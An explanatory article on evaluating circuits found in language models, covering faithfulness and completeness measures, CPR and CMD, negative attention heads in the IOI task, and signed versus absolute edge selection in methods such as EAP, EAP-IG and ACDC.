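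The tests of JuntaLearner covered five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The scores below are averages over the 15 combinations of model and task, and they give extra weight to small circuits.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one configuration per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
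| Patching one head at a time, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The tuned results are somewhat inflated because the experimenters chose the settings that scored highest on each measure. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than patching heads one at a time, but it was much faster on the largest model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

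Pinning witnesses contributed little to these results. None of the three standard configurations used it, and pinning all eligible later heads lowered all three scores for GPT-2 and Llama. For Qwen3, it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. One likely reason is that pinning blocks ordinary indirect effects along with self-repair. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where later heads attend, so they would appear almost useless if those later heads were pinned. Training on larger sets first improved all three scores on every model, which suggests that testing heads together matters more than pinning the others.

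JuntaLearner is less suited to finding negative heads. Patching a negative head usually raises the logit difference, so a method that scores heads higher for larger drops will tend to rank it near the bottom, even if it strongly influences the model's answer.

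## How does leaving negative components out affect faithfulness?

A method that ranks components by how much they help will usually leave the negative ones out of its circuit. If the circuit contains all the helpful components, it scores higher than the full model. If it also lacks some helpful components, the effects of the omissions on the score can cancel, and the circuit can match the model's score exactly while missing much of the mechanism.

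### Overshoot and cancellation

In a toy model with six heads, five each add 1 to the logit difference and the sixth subtracts 2, so the model scores 3. An ablated head contributes 0, so the empty circuit scores 0 and the faithfulness ratio $f$ is the circuit's score divided by 3.

| Heads running | Logit difference | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 3 | 1.00 |
| The five positive heads | 5 | 1.67 |
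| Any three positive heads | 3 | 1.00 |
| Three positive heads and the negative head | 1 | 0.33 |

The circuit with all five positive heads overshoots the full model's score, so a reader can tell that something is missing. The three-head circuit matches the score exactly, so a reader can't tell from faithfulness alone that it lacks two positive heads and all the negative heads. There are ten ways to choose three heads from five, so ten different circuits are perfectly faithful but wrong.

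Adding the negative head to one of these circuits reduces $f$ from 1.00 to 0.33, even though the head is part of the mechanism. Someone who built a circuit one head at a time and kept only heads that improved faithfulness would reject the negative head.

### Which tests expose the cancellation?

The three-head circuit passes the completeness test because effects in the toy model are additive. Knocking out one of its heads leaves both the circuit and the model at 2, and knocking out all three leaves both at 0.

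Measuring what the model loses without the circuit doesn't help either. Without the circuit's three heads, the other two positive heads add 2 and the negative head subtracts 2, so the model scores 0. The circuit therefore has a kill of 1 as well as a faithfulness of 1. When effects simply add, uncapped kill always equals faithfulness, because both are the circuit's share of the total.

In the alternative completeness test, ablating the circuit should bring the model down to the empty circuit's score. The three-head circuit also passes this test, since it uses the same run as kill. Mueller and colleagues are wary of the test because it is easy to reduce a model's performance without ablating the full circuit. Their benchmark has no automatic completeness score for ordinary language models.

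Ablating the omitted heads one at a time in the full model shows that their effects cancel. Removing either of the two positive heads lowers the model's score from 3 to 2, and removing the negative head raises it to 5.

The completeness test works better if the negative head's output depends on the positive heads. Suppose it subtracts 40% of whatever they write. With all five positive heads running, it still subtracts 2 and the model still scores 3. The three-head circuit also still scores 3, but knocking out its heads now changes the circuit's score and the model's score by different amounts.

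| Circuit heads knocked out | Circuit's score | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The kill also falls to 0.6 while faithfulness stays at 1. A difference between the two is a sign that components inside and outside the circuit interact.

GPT-2 small seems closer to this second version, because head 10.7 stops opposing the right name when the main name-copying heads are gone. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed the name-copying, backup and negative heads as groups and compared the effect of removing two groups together with the sum of their separate effects. If the effects added, the two would match. The interaction between the name-copying heads and the negative heads ranked first. The toy model shows how large such an interaction can be. Removing the positive heads lowers the score by 3, and removing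 the negative head raises it by 2. If these effects added, removing both would lower the score by 1, but it actually lowers it by 3.

So completeness tests should have some power to detect missing negative heads in real models. That power depends on how strongly the negative heads respond to the heads that the experimenter knocks out.

### A simpler IOI circuit that fits better

The IOI circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues compared it with a naive circuit that omits the negative heads, the backup heads and three of the less clear-cut early heads. The naive circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, but its logit difference is only 0.1 from the model's, so it is the better explanation if judged on faithfulness alone.

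The naive circuit does worse on completeness. When Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets of heads or whole classes from both the model and each circuit, the IOI circuit stayed close to the model, but the model often scored much higher than the naive circuit. We would expect this gap just because the naive circuit lacks the backup heads. The model loses only 5% of its logit difference without its three name-copying heads, while the naive circuit has no other heads that can copy the name. The gap therefore doesn't show that leaving out the negative heads matters.

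When only heads 10.7 and 11.10 were removed, the rest of the IOI circuit had a logit difference of 4.07, which is 0.51 above the model's. The circuit is almost equally far from the model with these heads (0.46 below) and without them (0.51 above), so the absolute difference $|F(M) - F(C)|$ barely changes when they are removed, even though the logit difference rises by about 1. Faithfulness measured as a ratio rises from 0.87 to 1.14, if the empty circuit scores roughly 0.

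The preprint by Wang and colleagues is inconsistent about the intact circuit's score. The main text implies 3.10, but the list of minimality results gives 2.62. Removing both negative heads raises the score by 0.97 from the first figure or by 1.45 from the second. The discrepancy matters more for the individual heads. When one is already in the circuit, adding the other lowers the score by at most 0.17 if the intact circuit scores 3.10, but by 0.51 or 0.65, depending on the head, if it scores 2.62.

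The minimality results also suggest that negative heads can hide the importance of other heads. To test heads 5.8 and 5.9, two of the induction heads, Wang and colleagues first knocked out the two negative heads as the set $K$. Removing 5.9 then lowered the score from 4.07 to 3.33, and removing 5.8 lowered it to 3.83. They don't report results for removing either head with the negative heads running, so the comparison is incomplete. But the toy model with a proportional negative head would predict a similar effect, since each positive head there is worth 0.6 with the negative head running and 1 without it.

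For the IOI circuit, the greedy search for the worst case found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The gaps it found for the naive circuit were similarly large. So the IOI circuit passes the easier completeness tests that the naive circuit fails, but neither circuit is complete.

Three of the four sets that Wang and colleagues list from this search include a negative head. It is hard to tell from this whether negative heads cause the incompleteness, because the paper's text and pseudocode describe different searches. In the text, the search chooses heads to maximise the gap between circuit and model. In the pseudocode, it chooses whichever head most changes the circuit's own score. A negative head changes that score a lot, so the pseudocode version would tend to pick it whether or not it contributes to the gap.

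### CPR and CMD

A single faithfulness score also depends on the circuit's size, which the experimenter chooses. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by measuring faithfulness at many sizes. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a method finds when it may use a fraction $k$ of the model's edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk.$$

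The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. CPR is the average height of this curve, and higher is better. CMD is the curve's average distance from 1, and 0 is best.

The two measures correspond to the two goals researchers have for faithfulness. A method scores well on CPR if it finds components that help with the task, and on CMD if its circuits behave like the model, including where the model's behaviour is undesirable.

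In the toy model where effects simply add, the two measures disagree about when to include the negative head.

| Heads in the circuit | $f$ if the negative head comes last | $f$ if the negative head comes fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **CPR** | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| **CMD** | 0.42 | 0.36 |

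Adding the negative head last gives a better CPR, and adding it fifth gives a better CMD. But CMD doesn't reflect the cancellation at three heads, because that circuit has $f = 1$ and adds nothing to the distance.

The first column also shows that circuits can have a CPR close to 1 without matching the model. The curve starts well below 1 and rises to 1.67, so the errors below and above 1 largely cancel in the average.

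Because the integral runs over $k$ itself, the largest circuits dominate both measures. With the ten sizes that Mueller and colleagues use, the whole model and the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges carry 85% of the weight, while circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer carry about 1.4%. This weighting is why random circuits, which recover almost nothing until they include the whole model, score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. Researchers can therefore learn little from a high CPR about the small circuits they usually want to interpret.

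A low CMD doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right components. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to contain a known IOI circuit so they could check how well each method ranks the true edges above the others. Edge activation patching, which ablates one edge at a time, had the best CMD, 0.02, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. On the model with the known circuit, it scored 0.28 for ranking edges, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two results come from different models and Mueller and colleagues ran edge activation patching on fewer examples than the other methods because it is slow.

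### What does a CPR well above 1 mean?

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition that used this benchmark. The highest CPR values it lists for IOI are far above 1. The table also gives the same method's CMD.

| Model | Highest CPR on IOI | CMD for the same method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.88 | 0.02 |
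| Gemma-2 2B | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.39 | 0.01 |

The whole model has $f = 1$ by definition and carries a quarter of the weight in the CPR. The smaller circuits in Gemma-2 must therefore average an $f$ of about 3.9 for the CPR to reach 3.20. This means they favour the right name almost four times as strongly as the whole model does, measured from the empty circuit.

At first sight, the CMD of 0.04 seems to contradict this. The average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance between the average and 1, so

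$$\text{CMD} \ge |\text{CPR} - 1|.$$

A set of circuits with a CPR of 3.20 must have a CMD of at least 2.2, so the two numbers in the table must describe different circuits. Mueller and colleagues build circuits by signed selection when they report CPR and by absolute selection when they report CMD. The Gemma-2 result is one of their baselines, so the same edge scores produced both circuits that greatly overshoot the model and circuits that match it closely, depending on whether strongly negative edges could be included. This is fairly good evidence that the overshoot comes mainly from leaving those edges out.

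The size of the overshoot varies a lot between tasks. For Llama-3.1 8B, the highest CPR that Arad and colleagues list is 2.39 on IOI but only 1.04 on arithmetic. Perhaps arithmetic has fewer or weaker negative components to leave out. But small circuits that fall short can offset larger ones that overshoot, as in the toy model, so we would need the whole faithfulness curve to tell.

A large ratio can also come from a small denominator. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one grammatical reading but turn out to need another. In a Pythia model, the circuit for one type of sentence had a faithfulness of 3.48, and the circuit for another had 0.20. The paper defines faithfulness as an average of ratios. If there is one ratio per example, a few examples on which the model has almost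 no preference could dominate the average.

Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 4.0 and 1.0. The circuit-to-model ratios are 1 and 10, which average 5.5. If we average the logit differences first, we get 2.5 for the circuit and 2.05 for the model, a ratio of about 1.2. So before attributing a very high score to missing negative components, one should check how large the model's logit difference is and how the paper takes the average.

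### Why does patching a negative head raise the score?

The benchmark uses counterfactual ablation. One of its IOI prompts describes Nick and John visiting a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", which should continue with "John". The counterfactual prompt replaces the second "Nick" with "Bob". Neither of the first two names is now repeated, so the name-copying heads should boost "John" little more than "Nick", and a negative head has no leading name to suppress.

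Here are some invented values for what a negative head adds to each name's logit, depending on which prompt supplies its output.

| Second half of the prompt begins | Adds to "John" | Adds to "Nick" | Adds to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nick offered" (original) | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| "Bob offered" | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| "John offered" | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Patching in the output from the "Bob" prompt raises the logit difference by 1.5. The head still suppresses names, but it now suppresses both equally, so its suppression of "John" no longer lowers the logit difference. McDougall and colleagues observed near-equal attention to the two names when they replaced the negative heads' input from the name-copying heads, which supports this account.

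The last row uses a counterfactual in which John is the repeated name and "Nick" is the right answer. The head now suppresses "Nick", so patching raises the logit difference by 3.0, twice as much. The choice of counterfactual alone can therefore double a negative head's apparent importance.

The faithfulness ratio partly corrects for this, because the counterfactual also changes the score of the empty circuit. In the toy model, reversing every head gives an empty circuit that scores −3. The five positive heads alone then score 7, because the patched negative head adds 2 instead of subtracting it. The ratio is

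$$f = \frac{7 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} \approx 1.67,$$

the same as before. This works exactly only when effects add and every head reverses by the same proportion.

The choice of counterfactual also affects each name's logit. In the prompts that Wang and colleagues averaged over, all three names are unrelated to the original ones, so the replaced head would mostly suppress other names and have little effect on the logits of "John" and "Nick". In the benchmark's version, the replaced head lowers both logits. The logit difference is about the same in both cases, but the probability of the correct name may differ.

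Replacing the components outside the circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, which *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) calls "context distortion". Among circuits of the same size, the paper finds pairs in which the one with higher faithfulness does worse on a separate measure of how well it preserves behaviour on held-out data. The paper explains that a circuit can score well because its components happen to work well with the replacement values, not because it better captures the mechanism in the intact model.

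Negative heads seem especially prone to this problem because their output depends on what other heads write. If the negative head in the toy model subtracts 40% of what the positive heads write, it subtracts 2 in the intact model but only 1.2 in a circuit with three positive heads. So a circuit that correctly includes a negative head may still run it at the wrong strength.

### How do researchers report overshoot?

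Papers from 2026 tend to leave faithfulness scores above 1 unclipped. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, note that faithfulness $f$ exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the model and falls below 0 when it does worse than the empty circuit. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, don't clip values above 100%, which they say indicate overshoot.

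That is clearly better than capping scores at 1 (100%), which would make the toy circuit with five positive heads look perfect. But the same papers use thresholds that set a minimum and no maximum. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the original and ablated runs. Rai and colleagues describe a common procedure that takes the smallest circuit to reach a target, usually at least 80%. A circuit that scored 300% would pass both tests. If the aim is to match the model, a range around 100% would make more sense.

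Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct builds an internal signal for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They report a second score, from ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, which is the same as kill but without the cap that Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges recovered 103.0% of the signal on their own, but ablating them removed only 87.3% of it. If the effects were additive, the two figures would be equal, so some of these edges must interact with the rest of the model.

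The faithfulness of 103.0% is also misleading because those edges don't form complete paths from the input to the signal. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu required complete paths, they needed 16,451 edges to get similar scores, 101.3% and 87.4%. The scores of 103.0% and 101.3% are close enough to 100% that they needn't mean a negative component is missing.

A circuit that mixes different mechanisms can also have a good faithfulness score. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a dataset that mixed arithmetic with a task about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. A circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and one found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The two tasks therefore seem to rely on largely different mechanisms, which can't be inferred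 from the mixed circuit's scores.

The benchmark's public leaderboard has one column of plain averages and another that averages the scores after passing each through a sigmoid, which compresses any number into the range from 0 to 1. A CPR of 1 becomes 0.73 and a CPR of 3.2 becomes 0.96, so overshoot still raises the score, but by less and less as it grows. This is reasonable for a measure of performance, as long as readers don't take a higher rank to mean a closer match to the model.

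Comparisons between papers are harder still. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the components, such as heads or individual neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or longer paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to start from the original run and ablate, or from an ablated run and restore
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

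Every study surveyed differed from every other in at least one methodological choice, such as the type of ablation. A faithfulness score of 1.5 in one paper and 1.2 in another may therefore reflect the choice of ablation more than the number of negative components each circuit leaves out.

### What do KL divergence and individual errors add?

Overshoot can't improve a circuit's KL divergence score, because any departure from the model's probabilities increases the divergence. KL divergence can also reveal some cancellations that don't show up in the logit difference.

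Suppose a circuit leaves out two heads, one that lowers the right name's logit by 1.5 and one that lowers the wrong name's by 1.5. The logit difference is unchanged, but both names' logits rise by 1.5 relative to every other token's. If the right name's logit is 3 higher than the wrong name's and its probability in the full model is 49%, leaving out the heads raises that probability to 79%. The omission is clear from the circuit's KL divergence from the full model, which is about 0.26.

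If a circuit omits two heads that affect only the right name's logit, one raising it and the other lowering it by the same amount, the final logits don't change and the KL divergence is 0. KL divergence can therefore reveal omissions that affect different tokens, but not omissions whose effects cancel on each token.

KL divergence is also less sensitive to overshoot than to undershoot when the model is already confident. With only two possible answers, a model that favors the right one by 3 logits gives it a probability of 95%. A circuit that favors it by 5 logits gives it 99%, and the divergence is 0.05. A circuit that favors it by 1 logit gives it 73%, and the divergence is 0.17. Both circuits are 2 logits away from the model, but the divergence is about three times as large for the one that falls short.

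The choice of metric changed the results in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, a method that goes through a model's edges and removes those that hardly affect the metric. When the search maximised the logit difference, it didn't find GPT-2 small's negative heads at any threshold. With KL divergence, it found them at a low threshold, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't documented. The paper treats these extra heads as errors, but some might be real, since KL divergence depends on the whole vocabulary and not just the two names that the logit difference compares.

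*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also uses KL divergence, and it shows that the score can depend on which edges the experimenter keeps. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. In the paper's copying task, this raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges. It could also restore negative edges that the search had left out, so the evaluation may test a different circuit from the one the search found.

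Averaging over prompts can hide errors as well. If the model's lead is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, both leads average 3 and $f = 1$, even though the circuit is off by 3 on each prompt. Reporting the mean absolute error across prompts would avoid this.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead compares the circuit's answer with the model's on each prompt. It checks whether both rank the same answer highest among a fixed set of candidates, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly and a circuit without its negative components answers all 100 correctly. The circuit agrees with the model on only 90 prompts because it reproduces none of the model's ten mistakes. If negative components cause those mistakes, leaving them out would raise the circuit's accuracy but lower its agreement with the model.

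Checking how often the circuit and the model choose the same answer would be much less useful for IOI. GPT-2 small already prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts, and removing the negative heads mostly strengthens that preference. The circuit would choose the same name as the model on nearly every prompt, with or without those heads. A circuit has much more room to disagree with the model on a task like Colored Objects, where GPT-2 medium is right only about half the time.

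## Do signed and absolute scores select the same circuit?

Automated discovery methods usually score each edge in the model by its estimated effect on the task metric, then use the scores to select the edges that make up the circuit. Signed selection takes edges in order from most helpful to most harmful. Absolute selection ignores the sign and takes the strongest edges first, including strongly negative edges that signed selection would leave until last. The two rules can therefore produce very different circuits from the same scores.

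### How attribution methods estimate a signed effect

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if we count heads and MLPs as the nodes. Patching them one at a time takes a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects from just two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L,$$

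where $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the original prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. The loss here is the task metric with its sign flipped, such as minus the logit difference. The formula multiplies the change that patching would make by the slope of the loss. If the score is positive, patching the edge should raise the loss, so the edge helps with the task.

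EAP uses the slope at a single point, so it can get the sign wrong. Suppose an edge has the value 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the logit difference is $3z - z^2$, where $z$ is the edge's value. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0, so its true score is +2. But the slope of the logit difference at $z = 2$ is −1, so EAP gives the edge a score of −2.

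Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, were concerned with a related failure, where the slope is zero at the original prompt even though patching the edge would matter. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several points between the counterfactual prompt and the original:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

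where $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. If the edge's value in the example changes in proportion to the embeddings, then with $m = 5$ the slopes of the logit difference are 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and −1.0. Their average is 0.6, so the score is +1.2. That is still short of +2, but it has the right sign.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG estimates with real patching effects on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The correlation was above 0.8 for EAP-IG on every task and always lower for EAP, but individual estimates from both methods were often far off. Even a perfect estimate would only give the effect of patching one edge in an otherwise intact model, which may differ from the edge's effect inside a small circuit.

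### Top-scoring edges and greedy search

The simplest way to select a circuit is to sort the edges by score and take the top $n$. But some of those edges may lead to a head with no selected outgoing edge. Such a head can't affect the answer, so researchers usually prune it.

Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy search that works backwards from the logits:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
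2. List every unused edge that leads into something already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the largest absolute score, along with the component it comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has $n$ edges.

Every component in the circuit then has a route to the output, though it may still lack one from the input. On a subject-verb agreement task, many heads in the EAP circuits had no inputs, and pruning removed the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits entirely.

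Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores for both kinds of selection. They acknowledge that signed scores would give a circuit that performs better on the task, but such a circuit could omit important components that hurt performance. They argue that the negative heads in IOI belong in the circuit because they account for a significant part of the model's behaviour.

Signed selection can also leave out helpful edges, because edges from the same head can have different signs. L10H7 lowers the right name's logit on IOI prompts, so its edge to the logits should have a negative score. But it also leaves L11H10 with less to suppress, so the edge from L10H7 to L11H10 should have a positive score. A signed greedy search can't add this helpful edge until L11H10 is in the circuit, and L11H10's edge to the logits is negative. Unless L11H10 also helps through the last MLP, the search will probably miss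 the edge from L10H7. This is an inference from McDougall and colleagues' findings on the two heads, and patching the edge would be an easy way to check it.

Selecting edges by absolute score doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. On IOI, when the metric was the logit difference, the circuits that Hanna and colleagues selected with EAP or EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits selected by real patching effects soon exceeded 0.8. All of these circuits could include negative edges, so the negative edges alone can't explain the shortfall. Errors in the estimated scores probably contributed.

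### Does CMD penalise methods for finding negative components?

The toy model from the previous section has five heads that each add 1 to the logit difference and one that subtracts 2. Signed selection takes the negative head last, and absolute selection takes it first.

| Heads in the circuit | $f$ with signed selection | $f$ with absolute selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
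| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Mean distance from 1** | 0.33 | 0.83 |

(The earlier CMD figures for this model also count the empty circuit. On that basis, the distances are 0.42 and 0.92.)

Absolute selection correctly identifies the negative head as the strongest component, but its circuits are further from the model on average. A method that missed the head and gave it a score of 0 would select it last and get a better result.

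Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that CMD penalizes methods for finding strong negative components. The benchmark's rules use absolute scores to select circuits for CMD, so such a method will include these components early, which lowers $f$ and raises CMD. They also point out that CMD gives a method no credit for getting the signs right.

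Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes how EAP calculates gradients, partly by treating the layer normalisation scale as constant. Rushing and Nanda showed that removing a helpful component can shrink that scale and enlarge the remaining logits, so holding it constant should prevent some helpful edges from looking harmful. GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the input version of EAP-IG, but the two methods had similar CMD scores. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at distinguishing positive from negative edges, which would raise CPR but not CMD. This is plausible, though comparing the estimated signs with real patching effects would test it more directly.

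The objection's arithmetic is right, but one can reply that CMD isn't at fault. A circuit that contains only the negative head favours the wrong answer, so it doesn't behave like the model, and a measure of distance from the model should penalize it. The penalty comes from adding the negative head before the heads it opposes. Adding it fifth lowers the mean distance to 0.28, which is better than either order in the table. A method that identified the sign correctly could use it to choose such an order.

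The toy model also exaggerates the problem because its negative head is stronger than any other head. If the model instead had four negative heads that each subtract 0.5, signed and absolute selection would both take the five positive heads first and build the same circuits.

In real models, absolute selection usually produces circuits that match the model's behaviour much more closely than signed selection does. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the input version of EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.03 with absolute selection. With signed selection, its CPR is 1.85, which implies a CMD of at least 0.85. The corresponding CMDs for Llama-3.1 8B are 0.01 with absolute selection and at least 1.08 with signed selection.

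That doesn't fully answer the objection, because CMD gives very little weight to small circuits. Even if every circuit with 1% of the edges or fewer had an $f$ of −0.67, this would add only about 0.02 to CMD. So absolute selection might still produce poor small circuits, which are the ones researchers most want to interpret. The full faithfulness curve would show whether this happens.

*Query Circuits* (2025) clips and reverses the distance that CMD averages, so a higher score is better. If we clip the distance at 1 and subtract it from 1, the circuits in the table average 0.67 with signed selection and 0.33 with absolute selection. Clipping limits how much a very bad circuit can lower the average, but the two methods rank in the same order as they do under CMD.

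Better estimates of the sign may not improve CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with a rule called RelP and finds that it works well, as measured by CMD, on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks. If the paper follows the benchmark in using absolute scores, its results can't show whether RelP also gets more of the signs right.

### The metric can hide negative components from the search

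ACDC combines scoring and selection. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time. If patching an edge increases the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes that edge and tests the next one in the reduced model.

When the metric is the logit difference, ACDC keeps an edge only if removing it lowers the logit difference by at least $\tau$. Removing a negative edge raises the logit difference, so ACDC discards it. This explains why ACDC didn't find GPT-2 small's negative heads at any threshold with this metric. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that the other methods it tested also tend to miss harmful components, because each optimises a single metric.

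With KL divergence, ACDC found the negative heads only when the threshold was very small. At a larger threshold, every head it found belonged to the published IOI circuit, but it missed the negative heads.

The toy model illustrates one possible reason. Suppose there are only two possible answers and ACDC tests the negative head first, as it might in GPT-2 small, where the negative heads are in the last two layers. Removing the head raises the lead from 3 to 5 and the KL divergence to 0.053. ACDC therefore keeps the head if the threshold is below 0.053 and otherwise removes it.

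| | $\tau = 0.04$ | $\tau = 0.06$ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Kept | Removed |
| Positive heads kept | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Lead of the final circuit | 2 | 2 |
| KL divergence from the model | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With the larger threshold, ACDC removes the negative head, which raises the circuit's lead above 3. Removing the next two positive heads brings the lead back to 3 and reduces the divergence, so ACDC removes them too. It then removes one more head, because doing so raises the divergence by only 0.031. The final circuit contains two of the six heads, while the circuit found with the smaller threshold contains five and has the same divergence.

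A head that adds 2 would be much less likely to be removed, because KL divergence is more sensitive to undershoot than to overshoot when the model is confident and right. KL divergence therefore makes negative heads look less important than positive heads of the same strength.

The paper also tried two other rules for removing edges:

- **Match the model's logit difference.** ACDC removes an edge if this doesn't move the circuit much further from the model's value. In one run with an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the model's is about 3.56. When the circuit was above the model, ACDC discarded edges that it would otherwise have kept, so the result depended on the order of testing.
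- **Keep any edge with a large effect in either direction.** This is absolute selection applied at each step, and one might expect it to recover the negative heads. But on IOI it recovered the published circuit even less well than using the signed logit difference.

Another method in the same comparison also ignores signs but did much better. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) estimates each component's effect much as EAP does, but takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. The paper measured how well each method separated the edges in the published IOI circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance. When all the methods used the logit difference, HISP scored 0.84 and ACDC 0.59. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87.

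These scores cover all the edges in the circuit, so they don't show how well HISP finds the negative ones. The published circuit may also contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones, according to the paper. Still, HISP has a clear advantage in finding components that help on some prompts and hurt on others, because it averages absolute effects. If an edge adds 2 on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average effect is 0, so selecting edges by the signed or absolute value of that average will miss it. The average of its absolute effects is 2.

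Differences in probability can also obscure components with negative effects, as Zhang and Nanda report. Hanna and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid using probability for tasks with a single right answer. One likely reason for the problem is that the right answer's probability can't rise much when it is already high. In the toy model with two possible answers, removing the head that subtracts 2 raises the right answer's probability by 4 percentage points, while removing a head that adds 2 would lower it by 22, even though the two effects are the same size in logits.

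KL divergence can't replace the logit difference in ordinary EAP. The full model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the slope there is also 0 and every edge gets a score of 0. EAP-IG avoids this by also measuring the slope at points away from the original prompt. Hanna and colleagues found that using EAP-IG with KL divergence removed the shortfall on IOI. On a task about naming a word's category, it also found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, when even circuits based on real patching effects were less faithful. They didn't consider this a clear success because the method might have scored well by missing important heads that hurt performance.

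### Edges whose sign changes between samples

Signed selection works only if the signs are reliable. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, calculated EAP-IG scores on ten samples of data from the same task. Excluding edges whose average score was almost exactly zero, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others for IOI in GPT-2 small, as did 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

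To filter out such edges, Nikankin and colleagues use bootstrapping. They draw several new datasets from the original examples, with replacement, and score every edge on each one. An edge with mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over $\tau$ resamples (here $\tau$ is a count, not ACDC's threshold) has the interval

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\tau}}.$$

They keep the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed cut-off on the positive or negative side.

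This filter is more lenient than it appears. In a bootstrap, $\sigma$ already estimates how much the score would vary between datasets, so dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval too narrow. Suppose an edge has a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.008 over ten resamples. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.026, so the sign is uncertain. The formula above gives 0.005 to 0.015, so the edge would pass a cut-off of 0. More resamples would narrow the interval further without adding any data.

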